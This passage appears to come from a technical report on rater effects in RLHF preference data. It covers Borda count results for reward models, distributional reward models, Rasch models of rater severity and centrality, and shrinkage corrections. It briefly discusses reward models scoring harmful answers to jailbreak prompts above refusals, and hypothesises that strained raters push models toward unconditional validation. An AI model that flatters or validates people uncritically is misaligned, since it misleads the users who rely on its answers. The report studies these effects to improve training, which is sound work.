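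Raters who stretch or compress the scale are harder to correct for, because taking score differences does not remove the distortion. *PEBS* (2026) describes raters who do this on a 0–100 scale and points out that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the pool.

### Raters who look at different aspects

Comparisons offer no such protection when raters look for different things. Suppose all raters agree that an output is worth its strengths minus its errors. Output A has 5 strengths and 3 errors, so it is worth 2. Output B has 2 strengths and 1 error, so it is worth 1. All raters would say on reflection that A is better. But raters who focus on errors pick B because it has fewer. If they make up 60% of the pool and the rest pick A, the reward model gives B a reward 0.41 higher than A's.

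This can happen even when every rater gives strengths some weight. A rater who gives a strength less than two-thirds the weight of an error will pick B. If A and B start out equally likely and $\tau$ is 0.1, the policy ends up giving B 98% of their combined probability.

Collecting several judgments per pair and keeping the majority's choice makes this worse, although it is a common remedy for noise. A single rater picks B 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. Halpern and colleagues note that training on majority labels also changes the reward model's voting rule. The model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule.

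The habit has no effect on pairs where one output has both more strengths and fewer errors. It matters when an ambitious answer with some mistakes is compared with a cautious answer that says little. From those pairs the reward model will learn to score cautious answers higher, including in new outputs.

### The Borda count theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what a reward model learns in such cases. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is not in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, their strategy, the instructions they had in mind or the day of the week. Here $z$ is the hidden context and $u(y, z)$ is how good output $y$ looks in that context. In each comparison, the rater picks whichever output looks better given $z$, or flips a coin if they look equally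 good.

Their theorem is that Bradley-Terry learning ranks outputs by Borda count, their average chance of beating the other outputs:

$$r(y) > r(y') \iff \text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any reward, independently of the others. It also allows a small penalty on large rewards, so the loss is guaranteed to have a minimum even if some output always wins.

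Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof that works for any distribution $D$ over outputs, as long as developers draw the two outputs of a pair independently and the best-fitting rewards are finite. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the pooled probability that a rater picks $y$ over another output $z$. Raising $r(y)$ slightly has no effect on the loss at its minimum, and setting the derivative to zero gives

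$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the model's prediction of how often $y$ wins, and the right side is how often it actually wins. The fit must therefore get each output's overall win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side is also the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to hidden context in RLHF.

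The theorem confirms that mixed consistency doesn't change the order of outputs, since a better output has a higher chance of beating every opponent. It also shows that an output's reward can depend on what else is in the dataset. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, output $a$ looks worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, output $b$ looks worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and output $c$ always looks worth 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority prefers the output with the higher average. But $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, while $a$ beats $c$ only 60% of the time. As a result, the Borda count is 0.60 for $b$ and 0.57 for $a$, so $b$ gets the highest reward even though it loses to $a$ in most comparisons.

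This reversal happens only if $c$ is common enough among the outputs. If developers sample $a$ and $b$ equally often, $a$ comes out ahead when $c$ makes up less than a quarter of the outputs. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of rater where raising the share of a third output from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. In the same example, with equal shares, making all raters half as consistent also reverses the order. So consistency is harmless by itself but can decide the outcome when raters also look at different things. The two types of rater in this example have different values, but the calculation would be the same if they differed only in strategy.

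In practice, the rewards can't all be set independently, because the reward model computes them with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that are linear in fixed features of the text. For some sets of outputs, the fitted model ranks one output above another even though every rater prefers the second, because other comparisons have more influence on the fit.

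### Regression recovers the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained by regression on absolute scores instead learns the average of $u(y, z)$ over the hidden context, because the mean minimizes squared error. In their example, this model would rank $a$ first. Their result assumes that every output is rated under the same mix of contexts, an assumption that fails when strict raters give 70% of one output's ratings and 30% of another's.

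Regression adds up the raters' scores for an output, while a Borda count adds up the share of outputs that each rater would place below it. Shifting or stretching a rater's scale changes their scores but not this share, so strict raters and extreme raters have no special influence on a Borda count. However, the Borda count also discards real information about how much better one output is than another.

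That information can be valuable when raters look at different aspects. Output A again has 5 strengths and 3 errors, and B has 2 strengths and 1 error. Suppose 55% of raters count only errors, scoring A −3 and B −1, and the other 45% count only strengths, scoring A 5 and B 2. B wins 55% of comparisons. In regression, A wins with an average of 0.60 to B's 0.35, because regression takes into account that the strength-focused raters see a difference of 3 and the error-focused raters see a difference of only 2. The two outputs tie when 60% of raters are error-focused, and above that regression also gets the order wrong. Regression recovers the mean recorded score, which matches the shared utility only if the raters' habits balance out.

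No algorithm can always recover the mean from comparisons. Suppose half of the contexts make $b$ look 3 points better than $a$ and the other half make it look 1 point worse, so that $b$ is better by 1 on average. If the numbers were instead 1 point better and 3 points worse, $b$ would be worse by 1 on average. Raters would split evenly in both cases, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish them.

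The two methods rank outputs in the same order if the deviations from the mean are independent across outputs and follow the same distribution for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning ranks outputs by their mean under this condition. Random slips meet it fairly well, but a habit of looking for errors does not, because it lowers the scores of some outputs much more than others.

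### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, the reward model predicts a distribution of rewards for each output, which represents how the output's apparent quality varies with the hidden context $z$. This spread would remain even with unlimited data.

In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each output. The loss when a rater picks $a$ over $b$ is

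$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model expects $a$ to win 92% of the time. If both are 2, it expects 64%. The model can therefore account for disagreement by widening the distributions, where an ordinary reward model can only move the rewards closer together. This is also the kind of model that did somewhat better than guessing when Zhang and colleagues tried to identify contested pairs. A second version, the categorical model, predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced reward levels.

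Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where raters chose the more helpful answer on some prompts and the less harmful one on others. The reward model's input does not include the rater's objective, but at first the objective could be inferred from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the original objective, its labels matched the human labels 63% of the time.

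They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's open language model, into several reward models. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, they measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe refusal. On ordinary prompts, they measured how often it scored the more helpful answer higher. The risk-averse models in the table score each output by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, so they avoid answers that look terrible in some contexts.

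| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

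The best risk-averse model had roughly half the rate of the ordinary one, but its accuracy was two points lower. Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one until the team made them risk-averse. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

The team could also tell from the models' outputs that something was missing from the input. They calculated the share of the variation in reward that the text explains. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the mixture.

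The experiment resembles a pool of raters who look for different things, and the relabeled half came from one judge following two instructions. But risk aversion worked because the harm lay at the low end of the distribution, which will not always be the case. The lowest score is −3 for the answer with 5 strengths and 3 errors, and −1 for the cautious answer. A risk-averse reward model would rank the cautious answer higher, though all raters agree it is worse. I would use the predicted spread to find outputs for closer inspection, and add risk aversion only where developers have a separate reason to fear the worst case.

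### Would a better reward model help?

The Borda theorem assumes a reward model that can distinguish all outputs. Real reward models first turn the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the reward from that, so two outputs with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out how this affects pooled judgments.

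A reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which knows the pooled choice probabilities for every pair, by exactly the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different outputs as the same. The agreement cost comes from choice probabilities that no single set of rewards can reproduce, however detailed the embedding. A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss, but it can raise the agreement cost by revealing conflicts between comparisons that a cruder embedding hid.

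In the basic example, output A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Matching each probability separately requires a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps add up to 2.08, but reward gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

Raters with a shared utility can produce the same cycle. Suppose accuracy, clarity and tone deserve equal weight, and three outputs score as follows.

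| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The three outputs X, Y and Z are equally good. If a third of the raters look only at accuracy, a third only at clarity and a third only at tone, then Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each time with two-thirds of the votes. Every output has a Borda count of one half, so the reward model gives them equal rewards. It mispredicts all three comparisons, but it gets the shared utility right. A high agreement cost is therefore a sign that judgments conflict, but the reward may still be right.

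When raters differ in consistency, a single reward model may also be unable to fit their pooled comparisons exactly, even if the comparisons contain no cycle. Take three outputs worth 2, 1 and 0, and the earlier pool with rationalities of 0.5 and 3. Fitted separately, each neighboring pair has a reward gap of 1.31. These gaps add up to 2.62, but the outer pair fitted separately has a gap of only 1.85. The best compromise is a gap of 1.10 between neighbors. By my calculation, this adds only about 1% to the loss, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the mismatch.

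Dong and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they made the embedding richer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest in between, so they conclude that the richest embedding can be worse than a moderate one.

I doubt that the last conclusion follows from the tradeoff itself. In their setup, a richer embedding keeps everything the poorer one contained, so the reward model could ignore the additions and do just as well. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the lowest achievable loss can't go up. Their lower bounds apply only to reward models that are never more confident about a pair than the pooled raters are, and the best fit is often more confident. In the example with gaps of 1.10, the best fit predicts that the best output beats the worst 90% of the time, when the true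 figure is 86%. The increase in their experiments probably comes from imperfect fitting, which is a real problem but separate from the tradeoff.

They also consider training the embedding and the reward together while the outputs shift toward higher rewards each round. They prove that this process can settle only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. However, unlike ordinary RLHF, their version has no penalty for drifting from a fixed starting model.

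The exact split of the loss doesn't depend on any of this, and it changes what developers can expect from larger reward models. A model that represents the text better will reduce the embedding loss but won't resolve the conflicts between raters. In the example with X, Y and Z, each rater has a perfectly consistent ranking, and the conflict disappears once the model is given each rater's identity.

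## Strict and lenient raters

The simplest thing we can learn from a rater's identity is how high or low they tend to score. Exam boards have dealt with this for decades, because an essay's grade should not depend on which examiner read it. Psychometricians, who study tests and ratings statistically, have built models that estimate each examiner's strictness and each essay's quality together. The same models apply when people give absolute scores to AI outputs.

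### Severity, centrality and stretch

Suppose four raters each score the same 100 outputs from 1 to 7. Most of the outputs are middling, and a few are very good or very bad. An accurate rater's scores form a hump around 4 that thins out towards 1 and 7. A strict rater's scores form a similar hump around 3, with a small pile at 1 because the scale goes no lower. A rater with high centrality still averages 4 but rarely gives scores other than 3, 4 or 5. The fourth rater shows the opposite tendency, extremity, and also averages 4, but with scores piled up at 1 and 7.

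Severity describes where a rater's scores cluster, and centrality how tightly. Stretch is how many points a rater's score rises when quality rises by one unit. A central rater has a low stretch, with scores clustered around the middle of the scale. Scores can also cluster around another point on the scale. For example, a rater who gives every output a 6 or a 7 will look lenient on bad outputs and normal on good ones.

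A rater may also give many 7s because the outputs are excellent, or give scores close together because the outputs are similar in quality. We need other raters' scores for the same outputs to tell whether the pattern comes from the rater's habits or from the outputs.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model. It builds on the Rasch model, in which the chance that a student answers a test question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. As Eckes (2009) explains in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, the extension adds further variables, or "facets", such as raters and scoring criteria. For two neighboring scores, $k-1$ and $k$, the model is

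$$\ln \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = u_n - d_i - b_j - t_k$$

- $u_n$ is the quality of output $n$.
- $d_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$. If outputs rarely score well on accuracy, for example, accuracy has a high difficulty.
- $b_j$ is the severity of rater $j$.
- $t_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, or how hard it is to get a $k$ rather than a $k-1$.

On the simplest scale, pass or fail, an output with a quality of 0.5 is rated on one criterion with a difficulty of 0 and a threshold of 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds of a pass are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, a probability of 82%. For a strict rater with a severity of 1, they are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a probability of 38%.

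If an output is excellent, with a quality of 4, the same two raters would pass it 99% and 95% of the time. A fixed difference in severity therefore matters most for outputs near a threshold. This is more realistic than subtracting a constant from every score, which would put some scores outside the scale.

The model lets us compare raters even though nobody knows an output's true quality in advance. For the output of quality 0.5, the lenient rater passes it and the strict rater fails it 51% of the time, while the reverse happens 7% of the time. The first kind of split is 7.4 times as common as the second. For the output of quality 4, the two figures are 4.7% and 0.6%, but the ratio is still 7.4, because $u_n$ cancels and leaves $e^{b_2 - b_1}$, which here is $e^2$. So we can estimate the difference in severity by counting the two kinds of split on any outputs that both raters have judged.

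Psychometricians call this property invariance. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes Rasch measurement as a tradition that puts invariance first. If the ratings don't fit the model, Rasch practitioners take that as information about the raters, the criteria or the concept they are trying to measure, rather than adding parameters to improve the fit.

The calculation only works if raters have scored some of the same outputs. Two raters with none in common can still be compared through a chain of other raters, which is why exam boards use a linked design. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves all the predictions the same. The model can therefore only show how strict raters are relative to each other.

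### Disagreement that the model expects

The lenient and the strict rater disagree on 58% of outputs with a quality of 0.5, although neither is doing anything wrong. If they agreed almost every time, the estimated severities would describe their judgments poorly.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, conclude from this that raters of different severity ought to disagree. They had 11,143 crowd workers answer ten questions about social media comments, 50,070 comments in all. Each worker judged 26 comments. Six came from a reference set that many workers saw, and about four workers judged each of the others, so that every worker was linked to every other through a single network. The severity estimates had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 would mean no measurement error. (A "severe" rater in this dataset is one who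 rarely calls a comment hateful, since a high score means more hate.)

They argue that the important thing is for each rater to be consistent. A rater who always scores two points too low is easy to correct, and the corrected scores are as informative as anyone else's. A rater whose scores are right on average but randomly two points too high or too low is much less useful, and no correction will help. Filtering out raters who often disagree with the majority removes the first kind of rater as readily as the second, and a group with a shared bias will pass the filter.

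When Kennedy and colleagues trained a neural network on the ratings, they also gave it each rater's estimated severity as an input alongside the comment. The network could then learn that strict and lenient raters label the same comment differently. A reward model trained on absolute scores could use severity in the same way.

Experience doesn't seem to make severity go away. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes studied the examiners of a German test for foreign students. The examiners differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings.

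To measure a rater's consistency, psychometricians take the difference between each score and the score the model predicts, square it, and divide it by the variance the model predicts. The average over all of the rater's scores should be near 1. A much higher value means the rater is erratic, and a much lower value means their scores are suspiciously predictable. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics of this kind to help remove poor raters.

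However, a consistent rater can score poorly on this statistic. Someone who counts errors and ignores strengths always applies the same rule, but the model assigns each rater a single severity, and this person will seem harsh on ambitious answers and generous to cautious ones. A filter based on fit could therefore remove this rater as careless.

Differences in severity explain only part of the disagreement between raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to scores from 1 to 5 that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. Even after the model accounted for quality, severity and criterion, the scores differed from their expected values by 0.89 points (root mean squared error), which is a lot on a five-point scale.

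Their data also suggest that the experts and the crowd workers differed in more than severity. Cong and colleagues compared the human estimates of quality with those from a panel of language models. The rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the three experts. The language models' estimates are not a definitive measure of quality, but if the crowd workers had differed only in severity, the standard model would have corrected for it and their ratings should have improved the estimates. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent, so a careless rater has as much influence as a careful one.

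### Wide thresholds mean centrality

If we use one set of thresholds for everybody, we also assume that all raters use the scale the same way. To capture centrality, we can give each rater their own thresholds, $t_{jk}$.

Two raters of equal severity might score outputs from 1 to 3, one with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 and the other with thresholds of −3 and 3. For an output with a quality of 2, the second rater is $e^{2+3} = 148$ times as likely to give a 2 as a 1, and $e^{2-3} = 0.37$ times as likely to give a 3 as a 2. The chances of a 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 : 148 : 55, so the chance of a 2 is 148/204, or 73%. The table compares the two raters.

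| Rater's thresholds | Chance of the middle score, quality 0 | Chance of the middle score, quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 45% | 18% |
| −3 and 3 | 91% | 73% |

A rater with widely spaced thresholds gives the middle score even to a clearly good output, a pattern called centrality. Narrowly spaced thresholds push scores toward the ends of the scale, which is called extremity.

The literature on AI raters is inconsistent on this point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write in one sentence that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have thresholds closer together. They then measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds and, correctly, read a larger value as more centrality. Eckes and Jin (2021) explain in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* that when a rater puts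 a wide range of performances into the middle categories, the lower thresholds drop and the higher ones rise.

Eckes and Jin use a simpler model that multiplies a common set of thresholds by one number per rater. A number above 1 indicates centrality, and a number below 1 indicates extremity. They applied the model to two sets of German writing exams. Severity and centrality were only moderately correlated in one set and uncorrelated in the other, so a rater's severity is a poor predictor of their centrality. Accounting for centrality also changed the examinees' ranking, which can happen when different raters read different essays.

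Another check for centrality needs only the ordinary model. A central rater gives good outputs lower scores than expected and bad outputs higher ones, so the errors correlate negatively with the expected scores. In one simulation that Eckes and Jin review, this check detected centrality better than the spread of the thresholds did.

### Ranking OpenAI's summarizers again

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 project on summarization. In this dataset, 15 trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles, with scores from 1 to 7 on four dimensions. The summaries came from 19 "policies", meaning all sources of summaries, including human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

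Two raters scored the same summary in only 371 cases. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on these with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for content coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. They attribute these low values partly to how often raters gave a 7. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all scores are the same. On factual accuracy, the two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

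Most of the 15 raters had a severity near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the policies, which indicates centrality.

Adjusting for these habits changed which policies came out on top.

| Scores used | Leading AI systems, best first |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | T5; a model trained on news summaries; the larger human-feedback model |
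| Model of quality without raters | T5; the larger human-feedback model; the model trained on news summaries |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Two human-feedback models; then T5 and the model trained on news summaries |

T5 is a Google language model that OpenAI trained to summarize, and the human-feedback models are those OpenAI trained with RLHF. After the adjustment, summaries from two of the human-feedback models scored higher than those written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe and central raters, including Rater 10, had scored the summaries from the larger of these two models.

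The evidence that raters differ is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the policy as another facet, but the data could not identify that model, so they fitted a separate one for each policy. Each fit needs its own zero point. Suppose two policies both have an average quality of 1. The first policy's raters have severities of 0 and 2, and the second's have −2 and 0. If each fit sets its average severity to zero, the first policy gets an estimated quality of 0 and the second gets 2. The adjustment has removed none of the difference that the strict raters caused. Policies can only be compared safely if their fits are put on a common zero point.

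The raw averages may also have been fairer than the new ranking implies. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so any constant strictness or leniency would largely cancel out. But coverage was incomplete, since full coverage of 639 articles with 19 summaries each would need more than 12,000 ratings. This is a single small dataset with few shared summaries, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

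### Raters who have given few scores

A rater's severity is easy to estimate from hundreds of scores, but a rater who has scored only six outputs may look strict by chance. Statisticians use shrinkage to deal with this, pulling each rater's estimate toward the group average, more strongly the fewer outputs that rater has scored.

*PEBS* applies shrinkage to reward models. The method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's judgments in the usual way. For each rater $j$, it then fits a straight line that turns the reward $r$ into the score that this rater would give:

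$$s = a_j r + c_j$$

The slope $a_j$ is the rater's stretch. The offset $c_j$ is the score they give to an output with a reward of zero, so strict raters have low offsets. The last step pulls each slope and each offset toward its average across raters. For the offset, the formula is

$$c_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j c_j + (1 - \omega_j)\,\bar{c}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{B}{B + V_j}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average offset, $B$ is the true variance between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. To find $B$, the method takes the variance of all the fitted offsets and subtracts the part that sampling error would produce.

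Suppose the variance between raters is 4 and the sampling variance is 12. The weight is 4/16, or one quarter, so an offset of 8 points above average shrinks to 2. If the same rater had given four times as many scores, the sampling variance would be 3 and the weight 4/7, and the same offset would shrink only to about 4.6.

The main test used 1,394 raters from PRISM, who scored outputs from 0 to 100. A single line for all raters predicted held-out scores with a root mean squared error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.33. Most of the improvement came from fitting raters separately. Even with shrinkage, the squared error was only about 16% lower than with the single line.

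Shrinkage matters more when ratings are scarce. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to do as well as one common line, while shrunken lines did better than the common line from five ratings onward. With about three ratings per rater, shrunken lines did worse than the common line.

On PRISM, severity mattered much more than stretch. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%, and adjusting both reduced it by 8.6%. Adjusting the offsets helped even after a shuffle had removed all useful information from the rewards, so much of the gain comes from knowing a person's average score.

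It is less clear that low offsets on PRISM reflect strictness, because each conversation has only one rater. Someone who received worse answers in ways that the reward model misses would also get a low offset. PluriHarms does not have this problem, because all 100 raters judged the harmfulness of the same prompts. The error fell by a similar 9.7% there. But a low offset on PluriHarms could mean that a person really considers fewer prompts harmful, which would be a difference in values.

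The slopes are just as ambiguous. A rater who habitually uses only part of the scale would have a low slope, and so would one who cares little about the qualities that the reward model has learned to reward. *PEBS* attributes the variation in slopes on PRISM mainly to differences in values, because it is far larger than rating noise could explain. The size of the variation shows that the differences between raters are stable, but habits in using the scale are also stable.

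The method also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Shrinkage hurts predictions most for raters with unusual habits and few ratings, some of whom may belong to groups with few members in the data. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, shrinkage, which treats raters as individuals, reduced the error by 5.9%, while P-GenRM, which sorts them into learned types, reduced it by 8.1%.

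### What the correction cannot change

*PEBS* includes a proof that the correction never changes how a rater's predicted scores rank the outputs. If the slope is positive, $a_j r + c_j$ rises whenever $r$ rises, so whichever output had the highest reward still has the highest score. The reward model picked the output that the rater preferred 68.34% of the time both before and after the correction. (One rater in the PRISM sample had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this did not affect the result.)

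A reward model that puts two outputs in the wrong order will therefore still do so after the correction, but the size of the gap between their scores can improve. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7% on average, though it hardly changed for the typical pair. *PEBS* links the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But a rater's offset cancels when we subtract one of their predicted scores from another, so the improvement must come from the slopes.

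One experiment also tested the correction in policy training. With the uncorrected reward, the policy's quality collapsed once its KL distance from the starting model reached 1. With the corrected reward, quality held up, and a judge scored the policy 2.16 points higher. The reason is not obvious, because an offset doesn't change the optimal policy and a positive slope only acts like a change in the drift penalty. The correction may have helped by making training gentler on some prompts, or just more stable. If so, developers might get much of the benefit by adjusting the drift penalty.

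The method failed badly in some tests with other base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. These tests used HelpSteer2, which has no rater identities, so its five scoring dimensions, such as coherence and verbosity, took the place of raters. When the reward model had learned from coherence scores, the correction reduced the error in predicting coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. When the same models had learned from verbosity scores instead, the correction reduced the error in predicting coherence by about 43% with each.

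In both failures, the reward model gave nearly all outputs similar scores. That makes a slope hard to estimate, because its sampling variance is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The failures are little evidence about people, since the "raters" were scoring dimensions, but they are a reason to check how widely a reward model's scores spread before fitting lines to them. On PRISM and PluriHarms, which have real raters, the correction helped with all three reward models tested, including a smaller Llama.

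### Severity that changes

So far, we have assumed that each rater is equally severe in all their work. But in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data, the same rater's severity varied from one policy to another, although some of that variation is probably noise from small samples. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls the assumption of constant severity too stringent and describes an extension that lets a rater's severity vary randomly around their average.

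Severity can also drift over hours or days. According to Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, earlier research found that some raters stay stable while others tend to change gradually. Uto's model therefore starts from the rater's severity in the previous session:

$$b_{j,t} \sim N(b_{j,t-1}, \sigma_j)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_j$ is small for a stable rater and large for one who drifts. The model uses another form of shrinkage, which pulls a rater's estimated severity toward their own recent past. Its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier models, which estimated every session independently.

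Drift, like constant severity, cancels out in pairwise comparisons. But if raters get stricter through the day and developers collect absolute scores for an old model in the morning and for a new one in the afternoon, the new model will look worse than it is.

The order of outputs can matter as well. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous output. For example, a rater's severity might average 0 and rise by half a point for each point of quality in the previous output. After an output with a quality of −2, their severity is −1, and they have an 82% chance of passing an output with a quality of 0.5. After an output with a quality of 2, their severity is 1, and their chance of passing that same output is 38%. These probabilities match those of the lenient and the strict rater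 in the first example, but here they belong to one person, who will look inconsistent if developers ignore the order.

Mignemi and colleagues tested their model on data from 100 people, who each rated ten odors on four qualities, such as pleasantness and familiarity. They compared models by WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data, where lower is better. A model with a fixed severity for each rater and quality scored 11,159. Allowing deviations for particular odors, including a separate severity for each rater and odor, lowered the score to 9,660. Adding order effects lowered it only to 9,646.

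The evidence that the previous odor mattered was weak. Some raters had large estimated effects, but the uncertainty intervals for these included zero. There was better evidence of a practice effect, with raters becoming better at telling odors apart over the first eight or so odors, and perhaps slightly worse at the end.

Much of the large improvement from odor-specific severities in this experiment may reflect raters' preferences. A person who scores vanilla lower than their general severity predicts may just dislike vanilla. The model counts that as a local bias, but under this report's definitions it would be a difference in values. The more a model allows severity to vary between outputs, the more likely it is to remove real preferences along with strictness.

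### Could strain shift everyone's judgments?

Changes in severity would mostly even out if raters changed independently, but not if working conditions pushed many of them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under sustained stress or see a lot of distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Unlike a change in severity, this preference would also affect pairwise comparisons.

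A simple calculation illustrates how strain on raters can affect the policy. Suppose raters make 20% of judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance of picking the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47, and the reward model scores the comforting answer ln(53/47) ≈ 0.12 higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, even this small difference leads the policy to give the comforting answer 77% of their combined probability.

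Hiring more raters from the same workplace would not remove the shift, and it would add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

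The whole idea is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. If the hypothesis is right, they expect raters to favor validating answers more as they see more distressing content, and the resulting models to be unusually comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral questions. They would count stable judgments over time, after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes, as evidence against it.

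Outsiders can test the prediction about models, but a company might have trained a comforting model to be that way on purpose. Testing the prediction about exposure is more direct, but it requires records of who rated what and when, which only the developers and their contractors have.

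## Raters who look for errors and raters who look for strengths

"Looking for errors" can describe what a rater notices or what a rater records. The raters in the earlier example counted errors and didn't notice strengths. Another rater may see an output's strengths but respond only when something is wrong. This rater's opinion is accurate, but the data won't include it when the output is good.

### Who presses which button

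Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied the recording habit by having volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteer could press a reward button, a punishment button or neither. Each rat had one correct direction and everyone taught the same behavior, so the volunteers' responses could differ in strategy but hardly in values.

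The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by how often the volunteer responded. In the table, "responds" means more than half the time.

| Strategy | After a correct move | After an incorrect move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Responds | Responds | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Responds | Stays silent | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Stays silent | Responds | 6 |
| Inactive | Stays silent | Stays silent | 3 |

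*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), lists the same counts as numbers of participants. The counts must be of sessions, because only 169 people took part.

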